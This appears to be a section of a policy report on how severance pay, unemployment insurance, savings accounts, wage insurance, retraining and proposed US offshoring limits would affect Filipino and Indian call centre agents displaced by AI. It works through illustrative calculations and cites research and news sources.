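Other protections in the Code don't cover contact centres. Only factories, mines and plantations with at least 300 workers need government permission for layoffs, and only workers in those three kinds of workplace are entitled to half pay when they are temporarily without work. Contact centres can avoid retrenchment (severance) pay by hiring agents on fixed-term contracts, because the end of a fixed-term contract doesn't count as retrenchment. Agents on these contracts qualify for gratuity, an end-of-service payment, after one year.

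The Code also creates a reskilling fund. The employer pays in 15 days' wages for each worker it dismisses, and the fund passes the money on to the worker, who does not have to spend it on training. The central government set up its own fund in May 2026, according to Taxmann's *Govt. Establishes Worker Re-skilling Fund Under IR Code* (2026). But PRS India's *Industrial Relations (Central) Rules, 2026* explains that the central rules mainly cover state-owned companies and industries such as railways, banks and mines. State governments are responsible for most private firms, so an agent in Bengaluru depends on Karnataka's arrangements.

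Employees' State Insurance (ESI), a contributory scheme for lower-paid formal workers, pays members who lose their jobs half their wages for up to 90 days, once in a lifetime, according to Emkay Global's *ESIC extends Atal Beemit Vyakti Kalyan Yojana Till June 2027* (2026). A notice from ESIC (2025), the corporation that runs the scheme, shows that it had reduced the required period of insured work from two years to one. The government has renewed the benefit only until June 2027.

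ESI covers workers with wages of up to 21,000 rupees a month. Unions were still demanding a higher limit in September 2026, according to Bartaman Patrika's *পিএফের পর এবার ইএসআইতেও বেতন সীমা বাড়ানোর দাবি* (2026). An agent with gross pay of 25,000 rupees would once have earned too much to qualify. But since December 2025 the limit has applied to basic pay and cost-of-living allowance instead of gross pay, according to HRStop's *ESIC 2025 Wages Definition*, a page by a payroll software company. This change would bring in many more agents.

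India's Industrial Relations Code makes some retrenchment pay smaller because its definition of wages excludes housing and travel allowances, overtime and commission. If the excluded amounts exceed half of total pay, the excess counts as wages. Retrenchment pay for an agent earning 25,000 rupees could therefore be based on as little as 12,500 rupees.

### One agent's payments

The table adds up the payments for two agents with four years' service, each earning 25,000 a month in local currency. It assumes that the Filipino agent's employer declares redundancy. It also assumes that the Indian agent has countable wages of 15,000 rupees, is covered by a working reskilling fund and is out of work for three months. The ten-year losses come from the earlier projection, with the main Philippine illustration scaled to 25,000 pesos a month.

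| | Philippines (pesos) | India (rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| Severance pay from the employer | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| Reskilling fund | none | 7,500 |
| Unemployment benefit | 20,000 | 22,500 |
| Total | 120,000 | 60,000 |
| Total in months of pay | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Ten-year earnings loss | 484,000 | 541,000 |
| Share of the loss replaced | 25% | 11% |

The Filipino agent loses about 100,000 pesos in the first year, after discounting. The payments cover that and leave 20,000 pesos, about 5% of the remaining 384,000-peso loss. If the employer instead says it is cutting staff to prevent losses, the payments total only 70,000 pesos, or 14% of the ten-year loss. In the Indian case, the payments cover only about half of the first-year loss.

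These are also best cases, because they assume that the employer pays in full and the agent meets every condition. Actual support can be far lower, as it was for Brazilian exporters' workers, whose replacement rate was 6%.

### What four kinds of support would pay

Consider four possible schemes for the same Filipino agent, each on its own:

- Severance pay of one month per year of service.
- Unemployment insurance that pays half the old wage for up to six months while the agent has no formal job.
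- A savings account that has received 5% of the agent's pay for four years, ignoring interest.
- Wage insurance that pays half the gap between the old wage and a lower formal wage for two years.

The next table shows the total each form of support would pay, in pesos, if the agent became a clerk on 20,000 pesos a month or took informal work at 12,500 a month, in either case after two months, or found no work for a year.

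| | Clerk | Informal work | No work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay lost in the first year | 100,000 | 175,000 | 300,000 |
| Severance pay | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Unemployment insurance | 25,000 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Savings account | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Wage insurance | 60,000 | 0 | 0 |

Only unemployment insurance pays more to agents who lose more. Wage insurance does the reverse, because it requires a formal job.

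### Severance pay

Severance pay is easy to run and costs the government little, because the employer pays it once and nobody has to check whether the worker has found a job. It also rises with tenure, as lasting wage losses tend to do. *Compensating displaced workers* argues that this makes fixed payments a workable, though crude, substitute for insuring each worker's actual wage loss.

Severance pay doesn't penalise a worker for finding a job, but the cash makes it easier to wait before taking one. *Job Displacement Insurance in Developing Countries*, by Gerard, Gonzaga and Naritomi, reviews a study by Card, Chetty and Weber which found that severance pay delayed Austrians' return to work, though less than unemployment insurance did. Some delay may be worthwhile if it lets a worker look for a better job than the first one available.

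Severance can be difficult to collect. Gerard and colleagues report that labour disputes are the main reason people go to court in Brazil, and that unpaid severance is the most common issue in those disputes. A contact centre that has just lost its largest client may not have the cash to pay severance.

### Unemployment insurance where informal work is common

Many economists have assumed that unemployment insurance is especially wasteful in countries with a lot of informal work, because people can collect benefits while working off the books. Gerard and Gonzaga tested this in Brazil, where some laid-off workers could claim benefits for five months and others for four. Those with the extra month took longer to return to formal jobs, and some worked informally in the meantime.

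But that delay was a small part of the cost. Gerard and colleagues measure waste with a ratio:

Efficiency cost = (extra benefits and lost taxes caused by delay) / (benefits to people who would have had no formal job anyway)

Suppose a government adds a month of benefits worth 12,500 pesos. Of 100 laid-off workers, 80 would have had no formal job that month anyway, and they receive 1 million pesos in total. Another five delay taking a job, which costs the government 75,000 pesos in benefits and lost taxes. The efficiency cost is therefore 7.5 centavos for each peso paid to the 80. If only 40 workers would have been without a formal job, the same five delays would cost 15 centavos per peso.

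Brazil is closer to the first case. Half of laid-off workers still had no formal job a year later, long after their benefits had ended. The efficiency cost was lower than comparable American estimates. Within Brazil, it was about 6 cents per dollar lower where the rate of informal work was 10 percentage points higher, although the margin of error is wide.

Workers who lose formal jobs need support even where informal work is easy to find. Gerard and colleagues cite research from Mauritius in which losing a formal job reduced household spending by about a third, even though informal work was available.

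Insurance with little waste can still be expensive, because the scheme pays more in benefits the longer people go without formal jobs. If 4% of insured workers lost their jobs each year and claimed half pay for an average of five months, benefits would cost about 0.8% of payroll. If contact centres laid off 250,000 people in one year, as in the large Philippine scenario, the cost would reach about 3% of the industry's payroll. A fund would have to build up reserves beforehand or borrow.

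A firm and a worker may also agree to a fake layoff so that the worker can draw benefits while continuing to work unofficially. In Brazil, claims among workers with short tenure rose sharply once they became eligible. A long qualifying period reduces this risk but also excludes many of the young agents the insurance is meant to help. Charging firms more when they lay off more people would let the government shorten that period with less risk.

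### A lump sum or monthly payments?

Paying laid-off workers the same amount in instalments rather than as a lump sum could help them more. The International Growth Centre's *Mitigating welfare losses for workers after a layoff* describes research by Gerard and Naritomi, who linked job and spending records for more than 400,000 workers in the Brazilian state of São Paulo. Laid-off workers there received severance pay as a lump sum, then monthly unemployment benefits.

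The laid-off workers' spending rose by 35% when they lost their jobs, although their income was about to fall. Once the benefits stopped, they spent 17% less than before the layoff. They didn't cut back in advance, even though they knew when the payments would end. Spending also jumped by 20% in the weeks when monthly benefits arrived.

About 60% of surveyed Brazilian claimants didn't want all their unemployment benefits at once, mostly because they wanted to control their spending. Gerard and Naritomi's model predicts that paying severance in five instalments would protect workers better than a lump sum, with little effect on their job search. The Ethiopian experiment described earlier supports this, since monthly payments smoothed spending and only the lump sum reduced employment.

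Some people have a good use for a large payment, such as clearing a high-interest debt or buying a motorcycle to earn a living. The Philippines could make monthly separation pay the default and let workers withdraw part of it immediately. The full amount would need to leave the employer's account on the first day, because a struggling firm might close before making all five payments.

### Savings accounts

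Workers keep their savings accounts when they change jobs, which suits an industry with high turnover. They also keep the money if they resign, so an employer saves nothing by pushing them to leave. Gerard and colleagues count 13 countries with accounts that pay out the whole balance when a job ends. Only Chile and Jordan have accounts designed to pay out gradually during unemployment.

However, individual savings accounts don't spread risk across workers. Young agents have had the least time to save, and an agent laid off twice may have nothing left in the account the second time. Saving the 4.8 months' pay shown in the first table within four years would take 10% of pay, which an agent with children may need now. Chile partly addresses this with a shared fund that helps people whose savings run out.

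In theory, people look harder for work when they are spending money from their own savings account, but Gerard and colleagues point out that workers who give little weight to the future may treat the account much like free benefits.

India already requires many formal workers to save in a provident fund, mainly for retirement. Business Standard's *Govt raises EPFO wage ceiling to Rs 25,000 per month* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the cabinet approved raising the wage limit for compulsory membership from 15,000 to 25,000 rupees a month, which would require more agents to save. But agents who spend retirement savings after a layoff postpone part of the loss to old age instead of avoiding it.

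### Wage insurance

The best evidence on wage insurance comes from a US programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. Those aged 50 or over could receive half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years, subject to a cap. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people just above and just below the age limit. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, mainly because they spent less time unemployed. The paper estimates that the programme paid for itself.

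That result weakens the case for waiting, but it is based on older Americans. *Compensating displaced workers* warns that insuring actual wage losses is expensive to administer. Where part of a wage can be paid in cash, a worker and a new employer could also underreport the wage and split the subsidy.

A bigger problem for offshore agents is that the scheme may not cover most of their later losses. In the main projection, their earnings loss in year five averages 15%. Lower wages in formal jobs account for only 4 points of that loss, and informal work and joblessness account for the other 11. Paying half the formal wage gap would replace only 2 points, or about a seventh of the average loss, even if the payments lasted until year five.

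Wage insurance could reduce the other 11 points by making formal work more attractive. An agent who takes a shop job at 13,800 pesos a month would receive 5,600 more, for a total of 19,400, compared with 12,500 in informal work. The extra money helps only if shops are hiring. A trial would make most sense for experienced agents and specialists, who have the most pay to lose and may otherwise wait for a job that no longer exists.

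### People the payments miss

Agents who resign while on floating status can lose both separation pay and unemployment benefits, because the Labor Code treats their jobs as suspended rather than ended, and SSS doesn't count them as unemployed. An agent with four years' service who resigns in the fourth month of floating status could give up 120,000 pesos in total.

SSS makes exceptions for people who resign because of inhuman treatment or similar causes, but asks for substantial evidence. Months without pay might not qualify if the suspension was lawful.

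If an employer extends a suspension by another six months and then can't recall its workers because of a serious downturn, SSS counts the first day of the suspension as the date of separation. Claims are due within a year of that date, so an agent could become eligible with little or no time left to apply.

A simple remedy would be to treat anyone who leaves after 30 days of unpaid floating status as laid off. Firms would then have less reason to use the status to avoid separation pay. But they might dismiss some workers they would otherwise have recalled, so the government would need to check whether recalls fell.

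Freelancers have no employer to pay them severance, and the SSS unemployment benefit covers only employees. Insuring freelancers is difficult because one who loses a client hasn't necessarily lost a job, and it is hard to tell whether someone is working less by choice or because they can't find work. A savings account that online platforms pay into would avoid the need to tell the difference, but it would provide little to someone whose income was already falling.

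General anti-poverty programmes won't help displaced workers quickly. Gerard and colleagues note that many governments update their lists of poor households infrequently, and that middle-class workers may not become poor enough to qualify. India's rural job guarantee is open to anyone who applies, but it often fails to provide work or pay on time.

Young people who never get a contact centre job fall outside all four schemes. They have no previous wage to insure, and nobody can identify which applicants a firm would have hired without AI. If contact centre jobs decline slowly, this group could bear most of the total loss, so even generous support for laid-off agents would leave most of it uncompensated. Any income support for them would have to depend on low income or unemployment rather than a lost job, and general taxes would have to fund it.

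### Who should pay?

Making the employer pay for income support gives it a reason to avoid layoffs, but it has to pay just as its revenue falls. Four months' pay for 400 agents earning 25,000 pesos a month comes to 40 million pesos, or about $640,000. In the invented account described earlier, the firm earned $600 a month per agent after paying for the agents, so the payments would equal nearly three months of that margin.

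A shared fund would spread this cost, but firms with stable accounts would subsidise those with frequent layoffs. Gerard and colleagues suggest charging firms more if they use the fund more than their industry's average. They think comparing firms within an industry might weaken opposition from high-turnover sectors, which have helped block such charges elsewhere.

There is also a case for asking foreign clients to contribute, since they often make the decision that ends the jobs and receive much of the saving. A 1% levy on the Philippine industry's revenue would raise about $400 million (25 billion pesos) a year at 2025 levels. One year of the levy would raise more than twice the highest estimate of laid-off workers' ten-year losses in the small Philippine scenario. In the large one-year scenario, their losses would equal four to nine years of the levy.

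Clients might not ultimately bear the cost of a levy, because they could demand lower prices, forcing outsourcing firms to cut wages or profits. A small levy would do little to speed up automation. At the Indian prices used earlier, AI must resolve 46% of calls to save money. Adding 1% to the price of human calls barely changes that share, and adding 10% lowers it only to 42%.

An exit charge would more directly target a client's decision to end an account early. The client would pay the separation costs of agents whom the outsourcing firm couldn't place elsewhere. Philippine law can't easily bind a foreign client, but it could require the local firm to hold a deposit or guarantee from the client before work begins. Clients could respond by reducing accounts slowly as agents leave, which would prevent some layoffs. They could also sign their next contract in a country that doesn't require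 a deposit, so the Philippines and India would be better able to impose the charge together than separately.

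## Can retraining, employer duties or trade rules preserve good jobs?

Retraining helps when it leads to a job that an employer is trying to fill, but the Philippines and India plan to train far more people than could find better-paid outsourcing jobs there. Moving agents to another client's account at the same firm would protect their earnings more reliably, as long as other accounts need staff. The limits on offshoring proposed in the United States would probably take work away from Filipino and Indian agents, whether it went to Americans or to AI.

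### What the two governments plan

According to Nearshore Americas, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. has said the Philippines has enough money to retrain 340,000 workers, and his government aims to retrain one million outsourcing workers by 2028. The July outlook from IBPAP (2026) lists training projects with several government agencies, including an AI academy in Cebu, all free for employees. Training offered through employers can easily miss agents who have already lost their jobs.

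No public results seem to show how many trainees moved to better work. The closest evidence is in BusinessMirror's *Jobs, check! But skills, govt processes get ‘X’* (2026), where Haidee Enriquez, head of the contact centre association, complained that delays in government-backed programmes were slowing training, although about 100,000 contact centre jobs were open. If 30% of 1.68 million workers leave their employers each year, ordinary turnover creates that many openings in about ten weeks, so the number doesn't necessarily indicate a labour shortage. In People Matters' *Generative AI puts Philippines BPO jobs under pressure*, Leandro Aguirre, an official at the Philippine technology department, admits that the country is "a bit behind".

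Employers may be training agents less than they used to. Emmanuel David of the Alliance of Call Center Workers says firms rarely take agents off the phones for training because calls bring in money (Hufana, *Reluctance to integrate AI leaves BPO workers even more vulnerable*). Some workers pay for AI courses themselves. David wants the government to run a massive training programme.

India's plan is less suited to agents. NITI Aayog proposes an India AI Talent Mission that would teach AI in schools and universities, attract researchers from abroad and retrain current technology workers. Its proposals for current workers include flexible master's and doctoral programmes in AI, which few level 1 agents could enter. NITI Aayog also reports that 1.86 million undergraduates enrolled in an existing virtual internship scheme, but that completion rates remain low.

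### What trials of training have found

Most training programmes in developing countries have had small effects. In *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?*, McKenzie (2017) reviewed evaluations of vocational training, job-search help and wage subsidies, and many showed no clear effect on employment or earnings. Vocational training raised employment by about 2.3 percentage points on average. At that rate, retraining 340,000 people would put about 7,800 more of them in work.

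McKenzie argues that urban labour markets often work better than policymakers assume, which means many trainees would have found work without the training. The trials mostly covered young or unemployed people who lacked an agent's experience, so training could help agents more or less than the average effect in the trials.

Some American programmes that train low-wage workers for jobs in one industry have done much better. In the randomised trials examined in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022), trainees' earnings rose by 12% to 34%, mainly because they moved into better-paid industries and occupations. If an agent's pay had settled 15% below its expected level, a 12% gain would bring it to about 5% below.

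These programmes screened applicants, taught skills that many employers recognise, and helped people with practical problems that might make them drop out. They also worked with employers to learn which jobs were open. A short course in using AI tools offers little of this. But the screening that makes sector programmes effective also limits how many people they can help, and might exclude agents with weak English or little schooling.

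The jobs these programmes prepared people for may not last either. Per Scholas, one of the most successful, trained people for computer support, and NITI Aayog now believes AI can replace an entry-level support worker.

The evidence on displaced workers is more encouraging than McKenzie's average. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) studied US Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered retraining and longer unemployment benefits to people who lost jobs because of foreign trade. Government investigators decided which layoffs qualified. Hyman compared workers whose cases happened to go to lenient investigators with those whose cases went to strict ones, and found that approval raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. The yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the ten years, so the program reduced workers' total loss but did not permanently raise their pay.

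Hyman attributes the lasting gains to training more than to the benefit payments, but the payments gave people time to study. A Filipino agent with two months of unemployment benefit could not afford a year-long course. Public training would probably do more for long-run earnings if it came with a living allowance, even if the same budget covered fewer people. This also fits the European pattern, where countries that spent more of their labour market budgets on training had smaller losses, although that link may not be causal.

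In The Straits Times, Punongbayan asks what Filipino workers should "upskill into" and argues for judging training by placement, retention and earnings. Those are better measures than enrolment, but a programme can still score well by choosing people who would have succeeded without it. NITI Aayog cites a Singaporean scheme that trained over 200 engineers and placed 95% of them. Without a comparison group, the placement rate doesn't show how many needed the training to find work.

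### Are there enough better jobs?

IBPAP expects growth to come from healthcare, finance and other higher-value services. Even its accelerated scenario adds only 250,000 jobs of all kinds by 2028, or one for every four people the government hopes to retrain. Some existing jobs would also improve and turnover would open others, so there would be more opportunities than new jobs.

Projected revenue gives another rough estimate of how many workers could move into higher-value jobs. Revenue per worker rises by about 10% in both IBPAP scenarios. If a higher-value job brings in twice as much revenue as an average job does now, moving a tenth of the workforce, or about 190,000 people, into such jobs would explain the whole increase. The industry has 1.68 million people working in contact centres and related services. The estimate would be higher if a higher-value job brought in only 50% more revenue,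 but lower if inflation accounts for some of the growth.

India has a similar gap. According to NITI Aayog, employers there wanted 800,000 to 850,000 AI specialists in 2024 and would want more than 1.25 million by 2026. Supply was half of demand and growing by 15% a year, which implies about 700,000 unfilled jobs in 2026. Customer service workers would need the skills to fill these jobs and would compete with 7.5 to 8 million technology workers who are better placed to get them. The vacancies equal nearly a third of India's customer service workforce, but only about 7% of the two groups combined.

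Some agents can move up, but most can't, at least in the next few years. Experienced agents who already know a field such as insurance or healthcare are the most likely to succeed, and they also have the most pay to lose. For other agents, training for ordinary formal jobs in hospitals, hotels or logistics might prevent larger losses than training to supervise AI. Supervisory jobs may not be secure, because AI is also improving at the harder tasks.

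### Redeployment, notice and consultation

Redeployment means moving an agent whose work has ended to another job at the same firm. It is the employer duty most likely to protect long-run earnings. An agent earning 25,000 pesos a month who waits two months without pay and then joins another account at the old wage loses 50,000 pesos, compared with 484,000 for the agent on the same pay in the earlier illustration.

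Redeploying an agent may cost a firm little. A new recruit would have to learn the new account too, and keeping an agent with four years' service avoids separation pay of about 100,000 pesos. Jack Madrid of IBPAP told People Matters that firms have already moved many employees affected by automation into other roles, but he gave no figures. A legal duty to redeploy would matter most where a firm prefers a cheaper recruit or wants to drop a weaker agent.

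A redeployed agent takes a vacancy that a newcomer might have filled. The total loss should still fall, because a laid-off agent loses an estimated 270,000 to 570,000 pesos over ten years, while someone who misses a first job loses about 43,000 to 144,000. A duty to redeploy agents can't prevent layoffs when every account is shrinking.

Longer notice gives agents more time to find work before their pay stops. The Philippine Labor Code already requires a month's written notice to the worker and the labour department. Displaced Germans who spent one to three months out of work were still earning about 6% less after five years. If half of that loss came from the time out of work itself, avoiding the gap would save an agent about 70,000 pesos over ten years, after discounting. Notice is less helpful to agents on floating status.

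Longer notice alone is unlikely to make clients leave. Suppose a law adds three months' paid notice, agents do no useful work in that time, and a firm lays off 5% of its staff a year. At an agent's wage of about $400 a month, the average cost is $60 a year for each agent employed. In the earlier hypothetical account, each agent costs the firm $16,800 a year, so the increase is about 0.4%. But when a client leaves, the firm has to pay the whole cost at once, and a small firm might not survive that.

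A consultation rule would require firms to discuss new AI systems with workers before installing them. According to People Matters, labour groups complain that Philippine law regulates layoffs but gives little guidance on introducing AI. Early discussion could give agents time to apply for transfers, but would probably not change their earnings much by itself. The industry also has few unions to consult. Ronald dela Cruz, who leads a labour federation, told Hufana that workers without unions need a law because management will otherwise do what suits it.

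Such a law would work better if it applied to any large job cut, whatever the cause. Paul Quintos of the University of the Philippines warns in People Matters that some firms blame AI for layoffs caused by weak demand. If cuts caused by AI carried extra duties, firms would have an incentive to blame the market instead.

### Apprenticeships and automation taxes

Training and advance notice for current staff don't help people whom contact centres never hire. Punongbayan argues that firms need paid apprenticeships if AI takes over the simple work that beginners used to learn on. Firms may provide too few on their own, because a rival can hire the apprentice once the training ends. A shared training fund that all firms must pay into could solve this.

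The public cost of each additional apprenticeship depends on how many of the subsidised jobs would have existed anyway. Paying half of a beginner's 20,000-peso monthly wage for six months would cost the government 60,000 pesos. If every subsidised job is additional, that is within the range of what a newcomer would lose by missing a first job. If only one in three is additional, each additional job costs 180,000 pesos, more than the top of that range. Apprenticeships are therefore most promising for work that AI has not taken over but beginners can no longer get, such as handling complaints or insurance claims.

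An automation tax would make replacing agents more expensive and raise money for people who lose work, but it would have little effect on the easiest calls. At the Indian prices used earlier, AI saves money if it resolves more than 46% of calls, and a 20% tax on AI would raise that threshold to 56%. If AI can resolve 80% of password calls, the tax would have to reach 72% before using agents for all of them became as cheap.

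The Philippines could tax software that a local outsourcing firm uses, but would struggle to tax an American client that automates the work at home. The tax would fall hardest on local firms trying to keep the account. It could also raise the price of tools that help Filipino agents work faster, making those agents less competitive with agents in other countries. A charge on layoffs would avoid some of these problems because it applies to lost jobs, not software. Neither would preserve many jobs for long, so the effect on workers' earnings would depend mostly on how the government spent the money.

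### What the United States might restrict

The *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, which Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in the US Congress in July 2025, has two main parts. The first concerns employers that move a US call centre abroad, or at least 30% of its volume:

- The employer must notify the Labor Department 120 days ahead or pay up to $10,000 for each day of violation.
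- It goes on a public list for up to five years and generally can't receive new federal grants or guaranteed loans for five years.
- If it already has a grant or loan, it must pay a monthly penalty of 8.3% of the money received.

The second part would affect work already offshore. Agents abroad would have to state their location at the start of a call or chat and, in most cases, offer a transfer to someone in the United States. Companies would also have to disclose the use of AI and transfer customers to a US-based person on request. Call centre work under federal contracts would have to take place in the United States.

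The penalties for moving work abroad would not apply to a company that closed a US call centre and replaced it with software run in the US. A company would not be put on the list for its existing offshore accounts, so the penalties would mainly discourage new ones.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone and cable companies, opened a separate process in March 2026. *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (2026) proposes a cap on the share of customer service calls that these companies handle abroad, and the FCC asks whether 30% would be appropriate. Offshore staff would have to be proficient in American English, and customers could ask for a transfer to the United States. Calls involving passwords, bank details or similar information would have to be handled there.

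The FCC proposal covers telephone, mobile, cable and satellite television companies and the internet service they sell. The main rules would not apply to banks, airlines or shops, so the proposal threatens some Philippine accounts far more than others. The English requirement alone might help Filipino agents compete with those in countries where fewer people speak English well.

Suppose a telephone company handles 80% of its calls offshore, with 1,000 agents. A 30% cap on offshore calls would leave work for 375 of them. If the cap took effect within a year and 30% of agents left voluntarily, the company would have to lay off about 325 or move them to other accounts. If the cut were spread over three years, it would be about 28% a year, which attrition could cover. The FCC is asking whether to phase in the cap, and the timing could matter as much to current agents as the percentage.

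Neither the Senate bill nor the FCC measure had taken effect by November 2026, when Punongbayan described both as sources of uncertainty. PolicySoup lists the bill, the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, as still in committee. TechPilipinas reported in June that the FCC had set no date for a decision and that IBPAP saw no clear path to a vote on the bill.

### Would the work go to Americans or to software?

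Limits on offshoring make AI more attractive by making the human alternative more expensive. Suppose a call costs $0.50 with AI, $1 with an agent in Manila and $4 with an agent in the United States, and a person must also handle any call where AI fails. The table shows the cost of 100 calls.

| How the company handles 100 calls | AI resolves 30% | AI resolves 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Manila agents only | $100 | $100 |
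| AI first, then Manila agents | $120 | $70 |
| US agents only | $400 | $400 |
| AI first, then US agents | $330 | $130 |

If AI resolves 30% of the calls, the company keeps using Manila agents as long as it can. If a rule forbids that, the cheapest option is to try AI first, which leaves 70% of the calls for American agents. The rule increases automation, but it also brings most of the work to the United States.

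The result is different for simple calls. If AI resolves 80% of them, it saves $30 per 100 calls compared with Manila agents, which might not justify setting it up. Compared with US agents, it saves $270, so the company would have a much stronger reason to automate. If it did, only 20 of the 100 calls would reach Americans. Password calls, which the FCC proposal would require companies to handle in the US, are a likely example.

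A right to transfer to a US agent would have a weaker effect. If a quarter of callers used it at the start of the call, the cost of using Manila agents would rise from $100 to $175. The Senate bill gives people who reach AI a similar right, which would make automation a less effective way to avoid the rule.

Companies sometimes bring the jobs back. Fierce Network's *FCC wants to crack down on offshore call centers* reports that Charter Communications, a US cable company, plans to move call centre jobs to the United States. The chief executive of Sanas, which sells accent software to offshore centres, argues in Smart Customer Service's *FCC Advances Contact Center Onshoring Initiative* that the FCC plan would increase automation. Sanas could lose business under the plan, but the cost comparison supports the warning for simple calls.

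In either case, the Manila agents lose the work, and their earnings losses would be larger if the rule closed many accounts at once.

### How industry, workers and governments have responded

Business groups mostly oppose the US rules. IBPAP and two American business groups told the FCC that caps would raise costs and could worsen service, according to GMA News. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Reply Comments on Onshoring FCC* that the FCC lacks the legal authority and that most comments oppose the plan. The number of objections is a poor measure of public opinion, since companies facing costs have the most reason to file them. FCC chairman Brendan Carr (2026) says in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* that foreign call centres have too often meant security risks and confusing service.

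IBPAP's research head, Dominic Ligot, said in Malaya that the United States doesn't have enough workers to absorb the jobs. But if companies can't hire enough Americans, they have more reason to use AI. Ligot also expects greater US investment in AI to put offshore jobs at risk.

Worker groups want protection from both the US call center bill and AI. CTUHR's *US call center bill a threat to Pinoy BPO employees* (2025), a statement by a Philippine labour rights organisation, calls for sufficient notice, proper compensation and new jobs through national industrialisation. More formal-sector jobs in other industries would greatly improve displaced agents' long-run earnings, but new industries take years to build and might not pay as well. The group also warns employers not to use the bill or AI as an excuse for poor working conditions.

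The Philippine ambassador in Washington is lobbying Congress to exempt the country from the Senate bill, according to TechPilipinas. An exemption could preserve jobs in Manila, partly by drawing work away from India, but it would not stop clients from automating.

The government also wants the industry to find customers outside the United States, according to Panay News' *Gov't ready to aid BPO sector vs US protectionist policies*. Ligot puts North America's share of the industry's clients at 70%. If jobs are split in the same proportion, a 10% fall in North American demand would mean demand from everywhere else had to rise 23% to keep the same number of jobs, and clients in other countries can buy the same AI.
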